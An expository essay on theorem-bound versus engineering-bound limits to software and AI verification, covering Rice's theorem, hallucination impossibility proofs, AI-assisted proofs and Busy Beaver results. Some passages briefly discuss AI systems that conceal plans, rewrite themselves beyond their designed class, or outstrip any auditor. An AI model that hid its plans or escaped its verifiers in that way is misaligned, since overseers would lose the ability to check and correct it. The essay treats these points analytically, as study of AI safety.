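# Can More Capable AI Overcome Theorem-Bound Limits on Verification?

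## What a verification gap is, and two kinds of limit on closing it

In computer science, verification means establishing that a program behaves as people require. Engineers test programs, read their code and sometimes prove theorems about them, but these methods together rarely establish everything that matters. The verification gap is the difference between what people must know about a system's behaviour and what the available proofs and tests establish. AI affects this gap because models now write a great deal of software that needs checking, need checking themselves, and have become good at writing proofs. Some researchers hold that theorems make parts of the gap impossible to close, however large models become. Others think the gap exists mostly because verification is expensive engineering work, and that its cost is falling.

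### One program and one property

A very small program can illustrate the issue. It receives a list of items, counts them, reserves that many memory slots and copies the items into them.

```
count = 0                    (a 16-bit counter: 0 to 65,535)
for each item in the list:   count = count + 1
reserve `count` slots of memory
position = 0
for each item in the list:   write item to slot `position`
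                             position = position + 1
```

The property is that the program never writes outside the memory it has reserved. A program that breaks this rule corrupts neighbouring data, which attackers can often exploit to take control of the machine.

Suppose a tester runs the program on a thousand lists, none longer than a thousand items, and nothing goes wrong. The tester has learned only that the program handles those lists. A 16-bit counter cannot pass 65,535, and one more item returns it to zero. Given 65,536 items, the program reserves no memory and writes every item somewhere it should not. Real flaws can be just as narrow. Curtail's *Claude Mythos Is Now Hunting Your Memory-Safety Bugs* describes an out-of-bounds write in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, that occurs only when a frame has exactly 65,536 slices. It went undetected through 16 years and more than five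 million automated tests before an Anthropic model found it in April 2026.

Even running the fatal list may not reveal the bug. As AdaCore's *Secure by Design Principles* points out, a program can write past the end of its memory during a test without crashing or doing anything else a tester would notice. If someone does notice, that one list is enough to refute the property. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, the software engineer Alperen Keles (2026) puts the asymmetry in logicians' terms: testing makes "exists" claims and formal verification makes "forall" claims.

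Adding a line that stops the program with an error if a 65,536th item arrives repairs it, and the property then has a short proof. If the first loop finishes, `count` equals the number of items, *n*. In the second loop, `position` equals the number of items already copied, which is less than *n* as long as an item remains to copy. So every write goes to a slot between 0 and *n* − 1, and those are the slots the program reserved. The proof covers every list, including those nobody will try. It assumes that the operating system supplies the slots and that nothing else alters the list between the two loops.

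Formal verification means writing such an argument in a form that a machine can check, usually with a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq, whose small core (the kernel) checks each step. The company Runtime Verification has done this for part of a real parser with the same two-pass design. Its engineers proved that the counting pass never counts fewer items than the writing pass writes. A violation of that same relationship caused the vulnerability CVE-2024-53104. They had not finished proving the full theorem, that the parser never halts with an error on well-formed input, because they still lacked one invariant (a statement that stays true at every step).

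An unfinished proof is the hardest of these outcomes to interpret, because it leaves open whether the program is safe until someone finds either a proof or a bad list. Someone trying to prove the original program safe will get stuck at the step where `count` goes from 65,535 to 0, and may see the bug there. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case, in which work on the proofs exposed undefined behaviour (an operation to which the C language gives no meaning) in a compression library. But provers also get stuck on true statements, because they haven't found the right invariant or they run out of patience. With an AI prover, the cause can be even harder to find. Galois' *Formal Verification Benchmarks Are the Key to Ironclad Software Infrastructure* notes that when a model gets stuck,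 nobody yet knows whether the problem is its reasoning, its training or just a clumsy workflow.

### Soundness, completeness and tractability

A verifier is any procedure, human or automatic, that judges whether a system has a stated property. Testers, code reviewers, proof assistants and language models can all be verifiers. The specification is the written statement of the property, here something like "for every finite list, each write goes to a reserved slot". This specification only covers where writes go, so a program that copies nothing, or copies the items in the wrong order, also satisfies it.

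A verifier is sound if it never approves a system that lacks the property. It is complete if it approves every system that has the property. (Logicians also call a *theory* complete, in a different sense.) It is tractable if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the input size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³, but not 2ⁿ. None of these properties is worth much alone. A verifier can be sound and fast by rejecting everything, or complete and fast by approving everything. A more sensible verifier might approve a program only if the code compares `position` with the reserved size just before each write. That rule is sound and quick to apply, but it rejects the repaired program, which is safe without making that comparison.

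The same definitions apply to AI systems. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) treats the system as a function with adjustable parameters. The system "has the property" if its alignment score is at least 1 − δ for some stated tolerance δ, and a verifier is tractable if it runs in time polynomial in the number of parameters. Agarwal's central claim is that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once when the score depends on behaviour over an unlimited range of inputs.

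The verifier's access also matters. With black-box access, it sees only inputs and outputs, such as the lists a program receives and the results it returns. White-box access adds the code or, for a neural network, the weights. A white-box verifier can read "16-bit counter" in the code and consider what happens at the 65,536th item, whereas a black-box verifier has to happen upon a list that long and then see some visible consequence.

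### Four limits that the debate often merges

A theorem-bound limit follows from a proved result, so it holds for every method that meets the result's assumptions. *The Two Boundaries* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, states, "Better algorithms cannot solve undecidable problems." An engineering-bound limit comes from cost, skill, tools or computing power, and it can shrink as these improve. Arguments about AI blur this distinction, partly because "theorem-bound" covers results with quite different assumptions.

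The first kind of limit is undecidability. No algorithm can correctly determine, for every program in an ordinary programming language with no cap on memory or running time, whether the program ever writes outside the memory it has reserved. A program can be written to make such a write only if an arbitrary computation ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell in general which computations end. Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial semantic property, meaning any property that depends only on what a program computes and that some programs have and others lack. Undecidability applies to the class of questions as a whole, so a one-paragraph proof could still settle the question for one small program. This limit does not depend on any unproven conjecture. Avoiding it would require either a device that computes what no Turing machine can or a change to the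 question, such as considering a narrower class of programs or allowing the answer "don't know".

Next, cap the lists at 100 items of one byte each and cap the running time as well. The question becomes decidable, because one could in principle run every list. There are 256¹⁰⁰ lists of full length, a number with 241 digits. Nobody knows a method that avoids this kind of growth on every program, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Their belief is the conjecture P ≠ NP, roughly that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve. Neural networks run into the same difficulty. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, lists the verification of even simple properties of ReLU networks, a standard type, as NP-complete, which places it among the hardest problems of this sort. Großmann adds that such results describe the worst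 case and leave room for systems that are easy to check. A proof that P = NP, if it came with a practical algorithm, would remove the limit. (Not all hardness waits on a conjecture. Großmann also cites a 2026 result that checking simple properties of one idealised kind of transformer is EXPSPACE-complete, and for problems that hard, complexity theorists have proved that no polynomial-time method exists.)

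Finite samples impose a different kind of limit, on evidence rather than computation. The flawed program and the repaired one behave identically on every list of up to 65,535 items, so a tester who cannot see their code and tries no longer lists must give both the same verdict. That verdict is either unsound, because it approves the flawed program, or incomplete, because it rejects the correct one. Testing longer lists does not remove the problem, since for any finite set of tests some other program fails just beyond it. More computing power does not help a verifier that has only the same outputs to examine, and Agarwal stresses that the difficulty would remain even if P = NP were proved. The limit would no longer apply if the verifier could draw conclusions from the code itself, if someone could justify an assumption linking untried inputs to tried ones, or if people accepted a statement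 of probability instead of a guarantee.

The other kind of limit is cost. The proof above took a paragraph, but the standard library of the programming language Rust contains tens of thousands of functions. According to the Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering*, contributors spent a year writing 725 checking harnesses by hand, along with more than 50 proofs in another tool. Growth levelled off around October 2025 with only a small fraction of the library covered, though no theorem prevented further progress, and automatic generation then went further. The essay *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists similar obstacles (missing tools, expense, and organisations that do not adopt existing verified code) and predicts that AI will ease many of them but not all. Limits of this kind give way when labour,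 tools or computing power become cheap enough.

### What "scaling" may mean

Scaling means making AI models more capable by adding parameters, data, training or computation at the time of use. Its effect on the gap depends on what the stronger model is used for.

The model may be the prover, searching for an argument like the one about `position` and `count`, but for a program perhaps ten thousand times as long. A separate small checker then examines what it finds. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann thinks this suits language models unusually well. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that hallucination does little harm because the checker rejects any invalid proof and forces the model to try again. A stronger prover finds more proofs sooner, but it doesn't change the checker's rules or the set of statements that have a proof.

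A model may also take over the checker's job, reading the code and giving the verdict itself. No kernel then catches its mistakes, so its own soundness must also be verified. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that this leads to an endless regress, because any supervisor able to audit a general AI would have to be a general AI too. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) raises a more ordinary concern that reviewers who all work from the same requirements and assumptions can examine a program more thoroughly but bring no new evidence that those are right. A "stronger checker" can also mean an exact method with more computing power, which remains sound and can finish larger problems.

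Meanwhile, the systems to be checked are growing. A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions and computes a simple linear function on each. Agarwal notes that the number of regions an exact verifier may have to consider can grow faster than any polynomial in the network's size. The amount of ordinary software is growing too, because coding agents write it far faster than people did. The same advance in AI can therefore make each proof easier to produce and leave more to prove. Kleppmann expects both effects, and considers the volume of AI-written code another reason to verify.

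### Who holds what

Agarwal, Gumbau Mezquita and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy hold that the limits are permanent. Yampolskiy set out the idea in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016), and *On Controllability of AI* (2020) calls unverifiability "a fundamental limitation" on checking mathematical proofs, software and intelligent agents. Gumbau Mezquita writes that verifiably safe general AI is "not an engineering target deferred by current limitations". The claim is about a universal verifier and a guarantee that lasts while the system rewrites itself. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the safety of one fixed, finite system is decidable, though deciding it may be infeasible in practice.

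Others think the main limit is the effort verification takes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), written with the company Theorem, states that formal verification no longer takes years of expert effort, and offers as evidence security proofs for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Advocates of provably safe AI, who want machine-checked proofs behind critical systems, share this optimism. Runtime Verification's *AI is making software harder to secure* reports that Rob McHenry of DARPA, the US defence research agency, thinks formal methods combined with language models could "virtually eliminate software vulnerabilities" in critical infrastructure.

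Krentsel and colleagues, at Berkeley, place the lasting gap outside both proof and testing. They say a sound proof can fully establish that a program meets its written requirements under stated assumptions, but it cannot establish that the requirements capture what people want (the specification gap) or that the assumptions match the conditions of real use (the environment gap). Practitioners have begun to report something similar from their own work. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling.

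## Rice's theorem and the argument that scale cannot help

The claim that part of the verification gap is permanent rests mostly on two old results, Turing's theorem on halting and Rice's theorem on program behaviour. Both proofs are short, and much of the disagreement about AI depends on what they assume.

### Why no program detects every endless loop

Suppose somebody has written a program `halts(p, x)`. It takes the text of any program *p* and any input *x*, always finishes, and correctly answers "yes" if *p* eventually stops on *x* and "no" if *p* runs forever. That person could then write one more program:

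```
reverse(p):
    if halts(p, p) is "yes":   loop forever
    otherwise:                 stop
```

A program's text is ordinary data, so `reverse` can take its own text as input. If `halts(reverse, reverse)` is "yes", `reverse` loops forever, and if it is "no", `reverse` stops. Both answers are wrong, so `halts` cannot exist. The proof does not depend on how `halts` works inside, so it applies to a neural network as much as to a hand-written tool.

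Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. It uses a table with a row for every program and a column for every program's text, where each cell records whether the row's program stops on the column's text. `reverse` differs from every program in the cell for that program run on its own text, which lies on the table's diagonal. It therefore matches no row, even though every program has one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity*, Turing showed as a corollary that no algorithm can tell which statements of first-order logic are valid, a result Alonzo Church proved independently.

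### From endless loops to safety

Henry Gordon Rice showed in a doctoral thesis of 1951 that the same obstacle covers nearly every question about what programs do. Take the software that controls a drug pump, and let the safety property be that it never outputs a dose above 10 millilitres, whatever its input. Suppose a verifier `safe(q)` always finishes and always judges this correctly. To find out whether some program *a* stops on an input *i*, write this program:

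```
t(n):
    run a on i and discard its output
    output a dose of 50
```

If *a* runs forever on *i*, `t` never reaches its second line, so it outputs nothing and is safe. If *a* stops on *i*, `t` outputs 50 on every input and is unsafe. We can therefore find out whether *a* stops on *i* by giving the text of `t` to `safe`, without running `t`. A perfect safety verifier would give us `halts`, which cannot exist.

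Rice's theorem extends the argument about pumps and doses to any semantic property that some programs have and others lack. To prove it, we choose a program *b* so that exactly one of *b* and a program that runs forever on every input has the property. We then replace the second line of `t` with "run *b* on *n*". Now `t` computes the same thing as *b* if *a* stops on *i*, and the same thing as the endless program if it doesn't, so deciding whether `t` has the property would again decide whether *a* stops on *i*.

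Memory safety, the property of the list-copying program, is not strictly of this kind, because two programs can give identical outputs while using memory differently. The construction still works if the last line is an illegal write and *a* runs inside an interpreter that accesses only its own memory.

### The argument against scaling, premise by premise

Gumbau Mezquita and others apply the theorem to AI. Laid out in steps, the argument that scale cannot help runs as follows.

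1. A trained model, whatever its size, is an algorithm.
2. Safety is a semantic property, and some systems have it while others lack it.
3. The systems that need verifying can compute anything that is computable.
4. Therefore no model, however large, correctly decides for every such system whether it is safe.

The conclusion does follow, so any weakness must lie in the premises or in what people take the conclusion to mean.

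Premise 1 is hard to escape. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that any deterministic language model is a computable function, whatever hardware, data or training method produced it. Models usually choose their words partly at random, but this doesn't avoid the premise either. As the security company Pentera explains, if a randomised program always finishes and is reliably more often right than wrong on each question, an ordinary program can try every possible sequence of coin flips and return the majority answer. Calculators and code interpreters are also programs, so a model that uses them is still an algorithm, only a larger one.

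Premise 2 holds for much of what people mean by safety, but not all of it. Gumbau Mezquita defends it by arguing that safety concerns what a system does, not its source code, and accepts that structural properties, such as whether a machine has at most 100 states, are decidable. Some timing properties are also decidable. For example, one can check whether a controller responds to a given input within a thousand steps by running it for a thousand steps. People may also care how a system arrives at its outputs, for instance whether it is concealing a plan, and Rice's theorem as stated does not cover differences that never show in the outputs. Such questions can still be undecidable, as the memory example shows.

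Engineers more often avoid premise 2 by replacing the semantic property with a stricter rule about the program's text. A type checker, for example, rejects any program that contains a line adding a number to a customer's name, even if that line would never run, so it is sound but not complete.

Premise 3, taken literally, is the weakest. Every physical computer has finite memory, which makes questions about it decidable in principle, though answering them often takes far too long. A feed-forward network performs a fixed amount of arithmetic on each input and cannot loop. Großmann notes the same division in Agarwal's own impossibility result, which gives undecidability for Turing-complete architectures but only NP-hardness for feed-forward networks. An agent that writes programs, runs them and keeps notes in files comes much closer to what the premise describes, since with unlimited storage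 it could run any program, including `t`.

### One verifier for all programs, or one program at a time

Suppose all three premises are true. The conclusion still concerns a single verifier facing every possible program, and the order of the quantifiers matters a good deal here. Compare two statements:

- For every verifier there is a program that it fails to judge correctly.
- There is a program that every verifier fails to judge correctly.

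Rice's theorem establishes the first. The second is false. Any given program is either safe or unsafe, so of two absurd verifiers, one that approves everything and one that rejects everything, one is right about it. Neither is of any use, because we would not know which to believe. To know that, we need a proof or a counterexample for this program, and Rice's theorem does not imply that either is out of reach. (Gödel's incompleteness theorem comes nearer to that. For any fixed, consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic, some programs are safe although those axioms cannot prove it. Stronger axioms may.)

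The programs that defeat a given verifier are also built specifically for it. `reverse` contains `halts`, so a programmer would have to write a different program to defeat a different verifier. One could patch the first verifier to recognise `reverse`, but the patched version is a new verifier, and another program defeats it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) proves that no finite number of patches can fix every mistake. If a model that always answers "yes" or "no" were wrong about halting in only finitely many cases, a programmer could add a table of corrections for those cases, and the result would decide halting, which is impossible. So a larger model can correct any finite number of a smaller model's mistakes and still make infinitely many.

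### Verifiers that may answer "don't know"

This argument assumes that the verifier must answer yes or no. If `halts` can also answer "don't know", and does so for `reverse`, then `reverse` takes its second branch and stops, and `halts` has not given a false answer. A verifier like this is sound and always finishes. It gives up only completeness, so Rice's theorem does not rule it out.

A verifier that always answers "don't know" would also qualify. A verifier's usefulness depends on how often it gives that answer for programs that people actually write, and the theorem implies nothing about that frequency.

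Software engineers have relied on this freedom for decades. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, describes the usual method as abstraction, in which the tool discards detail until the question becomes manageable, in a way that can cause false alarms but no false approvals. One simple analyser tracks only the range of each variable. If *x* lies between 0 and 10 and the program sets *y* = *x* − *x*, the analyser subtracts one range from the other and concludes that *y* lies between −10 and 10. If the program then writes to slot *y* of a list that has only a slot 0, the analyser raises an alarm, although *y* is always 0. An engineer has to investigate that alarm, but if the analyser reports no possible bad write, there is none.

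Termination provers tackle the halting problem directly. Turing described the classic method in 1949, thirteen years after his impossibility proof. It is to find a whole number that falls with every pass through a loop and cannot drop below zero, which proves that the loop must end. In the list-copying program, that number is the count of items still to copy. Finding a suitable quantity can be difficult, but checking one is usually easy. *Termination Proofs for Systems Code*, by Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko, describes an automatic prover that could handle more than 20,000 lines of code, with nested loops and pointers, and that they tried on device drivers.

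In 2011, Moshe Vardi, then editor-in-chief of Communications of the ACM, offered an explanation for why this works as well as it does. He said most real programs that terminate "do so for rather simple reasons", because programmers almost never think of deep ones. His exception was the Collatz problem, which halves a number if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats. Nobody knew at the time whether this always reaches 1. By contrast, a tool based on the work of Cook and colleagues had found some very subtle termination errors in Microsoft's software.

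The method has drawbacks. *Termination Analysis without the Tears* (2021) divides existing termination algorithms into those with strong guarantees about their own behaviour but limited use, and those that apply widely but have weak guarantees. Donaldson adds that a tool which refines its abstraction after each false alarm may never stop. Many verifiers also rely partly on automatic solvers, which can be so fragile that renaming a variable breaks a proof that used to succeed. Engineers on one verified system at Amazon reported that this brittleness grew with the code until it delayed releases. Undecidability makes some "don't know" answers unavoidable, but this brittleness is engineering-bound, since no theorem requires it.

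### Can designers just write programs they can prove?

A more direct reply to the scaling argument is that designers choose which programs to build, so they do not have to judge arbitrary ones. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it adds correctly. For example, one can write a program that returns *a* + *b* unless some obscure computation ends within *a* steps, and is off by one if it does. This program adds correctly only if the computation never ends, which may be very hard to determine. Designers can still build a correct calculator, because it needs only one program that adds and they can write a simple one.

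The same policy works for larger software. A team can write the program and its proof together and refuse to ship anything unproved. It can also use a restricted language in which every program always finishes. These restrictions exclude some programs that would have been fine, but they make the check mechanical. The seL4 operating-system kernel is a well-known product of this approach. The obstacle there was the labour of writing the proof, which Donaldson puts at about 165,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C.

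Trained networks are made differently. Engineers choose an architecture and a training objective, and an optimisation process then finds weights that score well. Nobody had an invariant in mind for those weights, so a prover has no design to reconstruct, and Vardi's explanation for the success of termination provers does not apply to them. Großmann objects to the idea that training itself could build in the property, because training works from a finite supply of examples, preferences or written principles, all of them imperfect stand-ins for what people want, and the model must generalise from these to situations it has not met. A system that rewrites its own code might also leave the class of programs its designers chose.

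This counter-reply is strong, but it no longer depends on Rice's theorem. A network with fixed weights and a bounded amount of computation per answer is a finite object, so questions about its outputs are decidable. It is hard to verify because it is large and there is no legible reason for its behaviour. Designers can choose an architecture that is easier to analyse, or place a small proved program between the network and the pump to block any dose above 10 millilitres. The proof then needs to cover only that program. This works for doses because "above 10 millilitres" is easy to write down, but it is much less useful for a requirement like "gives sound medical advice".

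### Can scale remove a language model's errors?

A related claim concerns errors of every kind. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that no language model can be free of false answers, and Mohsin and colleagues use the same proof to argue that scale will never remove them. The proof is another diagonal argument. Xu and colleagues posit a "ground truth", a function that gives the one correct answer to each question, and count any departure from it as a hallucination. They then list all the models, treating each stage of a model's training as a separate entry, and all the questions. The answers in this small corner of such a table are invented:

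| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **4** | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| Model 1 | 4 | **3** | 2 | 9 |
| Model 2 | 5 | 7 | **2** | 8 |
| Model 3 | 4 | 8 | 2 | **1** |
| Truth A | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Truth B | 5 | 8 | 7 | 10 |

Truth A is the diagonal plus one, so every model is wrong at least once: model 0 on question 0, model 1 on question 1, and so on down the list. Truth B makes matters worse. Its answer to question *k* is one more than the largest answer that models 0 to *k* give. Model 0 is then wrong about everything, model 1 about everything from question 1 onwards, and every model makes infinitely many errors. (Mohsin and colleagues print a different construction for this step, which picks the model to contradict by the index *k* mod (*k* + 1). That index always equals *k*, so their version secures only one error per model. The result itself stands,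 by the construction of Xu and colleagues.)

The theorem is correct, and it covers every model that runs in polynomial time, which according to Xu and colleagues includes all existing ones. But the truth in the theorem is just whatever the models do not answer, and it has no connection with chemistry or the capital of Peru. Applied to a single model, the theorem has the same order of quantifiers as before: for each model there is *some* truth that it gets wrong. A flawless adding program also meets the assumptions. It is wrong about every function that differs from addition, but that does not mean it makes mistakes in arithmetic.

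Xu and colleagues accept that a larger model may reduce, and possibly eliminate, errors on questions whose answers take polynomial time to compute. But it cannot handle tasks that need exponential time, such as listing every string of length *n* over a two-letter alphabet. They acknowledge that their result does not account for errors on problems within a model's abilities, such as a wrong date or an invented citation. They also exempt models that draw on outside knowledge or symbolic reasoning. Mohsin and colleagues argue that a second language model cannot catch all of the first one's errors, because the theorem applies to it too. The theorem does apply, but a proof assistant's kernel only checks whether a step follows from fixed rules, and a correct kernel gets that right every time.

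Suzuki and colleagues argue that a model can make infinitely many errors and still rarely be wrong in use. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth, and so on. A model that is wrong about every question from number 21 onwards makes infinitely many errors, but a user meets one about once in a million questions. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, whatever the correct answers are and however often each question comes up, some training procedure makes the probability of error as low as one likes, given enough correct examples of the questions people ask. The procedure in their proof is deliberately simple. It memorises the examples and returns a blank for anything else, and the data it needs grow exponentially with the length of the questions, so the result can't be used to predict how reliable real models will become. It does show that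 the diagonal argument cannot explain the error rates people see, which Suzuki and colleagues attribute to data or algorithms instead. A low probability of error is less reassuring when an attacker picks the questions.

Some writers, including Mohsin and colleagues, have read much more into the theorem than it proves. Mohsin and colleagues write that infinitely many failures make hallucination "pervasive rather than exceptional", which does not follow. *The Scaling Trap*, an essay by guillermopower, presents their paper as a counterweight to the idea that models will keep getting more reliable with scale, and compares the hope of eliminating errors to building a perpetual motion machine. But a model's error rate could halve every year forever without contradicting any of these theorems.

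Mohsin and colleagues also make an argument that bears more directly on everyday mistakes. A model of finite size can store only a limited number of facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, and it has to learn each one separately because none helps to predict another. This constrains any fixed model, but a larger model can store more birthdays, and a model with access to a register can look them up.

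## What a stronger model gains on undecidable problems

Although no program can answer every halting question, better AI has recently helped to answer a good many individual ones.

### Why only half the answers have certificates

If a program stops, anyone can confirm this by running it until it does. The number of steps it took is a finite certificate, which other people can check by running the program for that many steps. If the program runs forever, watching it never confirms this, because the observer can't rule out that it will stop on the next step. Logicians call the question of whether a program stops semi-decidable, because an algorithm can confirm every "yes" in finite time but may never finish when the answer is "no".

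No algorithm, however clever, can identify every program that runs forever without wrongly including some that halt. If one could, we could decide whether any program halts by running it alongside the algorithm and waiting until either the program stopped or the algorithm identified it as running forever. But the halting problem is undecidable, so for every sound verifier, including any AI model, there are programs that run forever on which it never gives a verdict.

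For safety properties, a certificate shows that a program violates the property. If some input list makes a program write outside its memory, a search through all lists, allowing more and more steps for each, will eventually find it. If the program is safe, no such list exists and the search never ends.

The claim may still have a proof. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a sequence of formal statements. Each statement is either an axiom or a statement *B* that follows from two earlier ones, *A* and "*A* implies *B*". A machine can check every step, so it could test every string of symbols, in order of length, to see whether it proves the claim. If a proof exists, this search will find it.

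Blind search would eventually find every proof that the most brilliant model could find from the same axioms. But with an alphabet of 100 symbols there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings of a thousand characters, so it would not reach even a one-page proof in the lifetime of the universe. A stronger model can find such proofs. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that he had made with Claude. *A Riemann proof made with Claude arrives open to any checker* (Linford, 2026) reports that a prose draft ran to more than 250,000 pages and that the Lean version compiled within hours. The month before, OpenAI had released 372 papers of AI mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of them but expected some uses to follow once mathematicians understood the ideas.

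### The five-state Busy Beaver

The Busy Beaver problem, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, turns halting into a series of separate questions of increasing difficulty. It uses Turing machines, which are simple programs that read and write symbols on an endless tape. A machine with *n* states follows a table of instructions. For each state and each symbol the machine might read (0 or 1), the table gives a symbol to write, a direction to move and the next state, or an instruction to stop. Every machine starts on a tape full of zeros. BB(*n*) is the number of steps taken by the longest-running *n*-state machine that eventually stops.

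Anyone who knows BB(*n*) can decide whether an *n*-state machine started on that tape halts by running it for BB(*n*) steps. If it is still running after that, it will never stop. Therefore, no algorithm computes BB(*n*) for every *n*. Each value is still a definite number, though, and people have proved several: BB(2) = 6, BB(3) = 21 and BB(4) = 107.

Experts have been too pessimistic about this before. Radó wrote in 1963 that the four-state case seemed "entirely hopeless at present", and Allen Brady published its solution twenty years later. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that takes 47,176,870 steps, and the next year Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove that number to be the five-state value. An online collaboration of mostly amateur researchers proved it in 2024, using the proof assistant Coq (now Rocq).

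*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes a proof that covers 181,385,789 machines, enough to represent all 16,679,880,978,201 possible ones. The machines that stop were easy, since a modern computer can run 47 million steps in moments. For the others, contributors wrote "deciders", each of which settles a large family of machines and leaves the rest undecided. Most deciders rely on abstraction, like the range analyser that may raise false alarms. They look for a set of tape configurations that includes the starting one, contains none in which the machine stops, and has no step leading out of it. If a machine has such a set, it never stops.

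The deciders could not settle thirteen of the machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, settles into a repeating loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. At a trillion steps a second, that would take about 10³² years, so no test run could have exposed the pattern. The Rocq proof for another, Skelet #17, is almost 7,000 lines long.

The collaboration used no AI to solve the problem. In July 2026, Marcelo Fornet used Claude to translate nearly all of the proof into Lean, according to the community's monthly bulletin, BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026). The proofs for the last two machines followed within two weeks, so two independent kernels have now checked the result.

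### Six states and open arithmetic

The six-state busy beaver value is still unknown. Even machines that stop are difficult here, because their certificates can be enormous. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) reports that the current champion runs for more steps than anyone could write out in standard notation. Researchers know it stops because they proved rules that let them skip vast numbers of steps at a time.

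Other six-state machines amount to unsolved problems in arithmetic. The best known is Antihydra, discovered in June 2024. After a few steps, two numbers, *a* and *b*, describe everything on its tape, and the machine keeps changing them:

- If *b* is even, *a* rises by 2 and *b* becomes 3*b*/2 + 2.
- If *b* is odd and *a* is above 0, *a* falls by 1 and *b* becomes (3*b* + 3)/2.
- If *b* is odd and *a* is 0, the machine stops.

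Starting from *a* = 0 and *b* = 4, the first pairs are (0, 4), (2, 8), (4, 14), (6, 23), (5, 36) and (7, 56). If odd and even values of *b* were as random as fair coin flips, *a* would grow by half a point per round on average. Once *a* reached 12, the chance that the machine ever stops would be about 1 in 500, and each further point would cut that chance by another 38%. So Antihydra almost certainly runs forever. Nobody can prove it, because the values of *b* are not random and no known method rules out a long enough run of odd ones. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, finding the six-state value requires solving this Collatz-like problem.

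AI has still made quick progress on the six-state machines. The number of unsolved machines fell from 1,094 at the start of July 2026 to 797 by the end of September. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) for September names the growing use of AI solvers as a large factor in that month's gains. In Fractran, a tiny programming language whose programs are lists of fractions, Claude Opus 4.6 helped contributors find the Busy Beaver value for size 21, which BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) for March tentatively puts at 31,957,632. At size 22, the contributors found a program that poses another Collatz-like problem.

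*At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) describes a Gemini-based system at Google DeepMind that reached the same barrier by a different method. The system watches a machine run, proposes arithmetic rules for it and proves in Lean that the rules are exact. It did this for eleven six-state machines that nobody had analysed before, but did not settle whether any of them stops. One difficulty it had to overcome was that rules fitted to observed steps can be incomplete. For example, a rule fitted to Antihydra's early steps can predict every observed move and still omit the case where *b* is odd and *a* is 0, which may not occur in billions of steps. The model could add the missing case only because it had a tool for starting the machine in any configuration it chose.

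Larger machines can encode more famous problems. One with 25 states stops if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is false. In September 2026 Joseph Shunia presented a 120-state machine that stops if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. Two months later the proof of the hypothesis showed that this machine runs forever, which no one could have learned by running it.

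### What a fixed set of axioms cannot prove

Some halting questions have no proof to find, at least from a given set of axioms. Take any axioms *T* that an algorithm can list and that are strong enough to describe computations step by step. Now consider this program, which can refer to itself because a program can contain a description of its own text:

```
seek:
    for each string s, shortest first:
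        if s is a proof from T that `seek` never stops:   stop
```

If *T* proved that `seek` never stops, `seek` would find the proof and stop. *T* could then also prove that `seek` stops, by listing its steps, so *T* would be inconsistent. So if *T* is consistent, no such proof exists and `seek` searches forever. It is then true that `seek` never stops, but *T* cannot prove it. This is a version of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* derives from a machine of this kind.

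The argument shows that `seek` runs forever only on the assumption that *T* is consistent. Gödel's second theorem is that a consistent *T* of this kind cannot prove that assumption itself. It gives an easy way to build a machine beyond the reach of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, from which mathematicians can derive nearly all ordinary mathematics. The machine goes through every proof from the axioms and stops if one of them ends in 0 = 1. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* tracks the smallest known machine that ZFC cannot settle, assuming that ZFC is consistent:

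| States | Date | Discoverer | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson | None recorded |
| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear | None recorded |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew Wade | None recorded |
| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid | None recorded |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira | Discovery and formal proof |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer | Discovery and formal proof |
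| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov | Formal proof |

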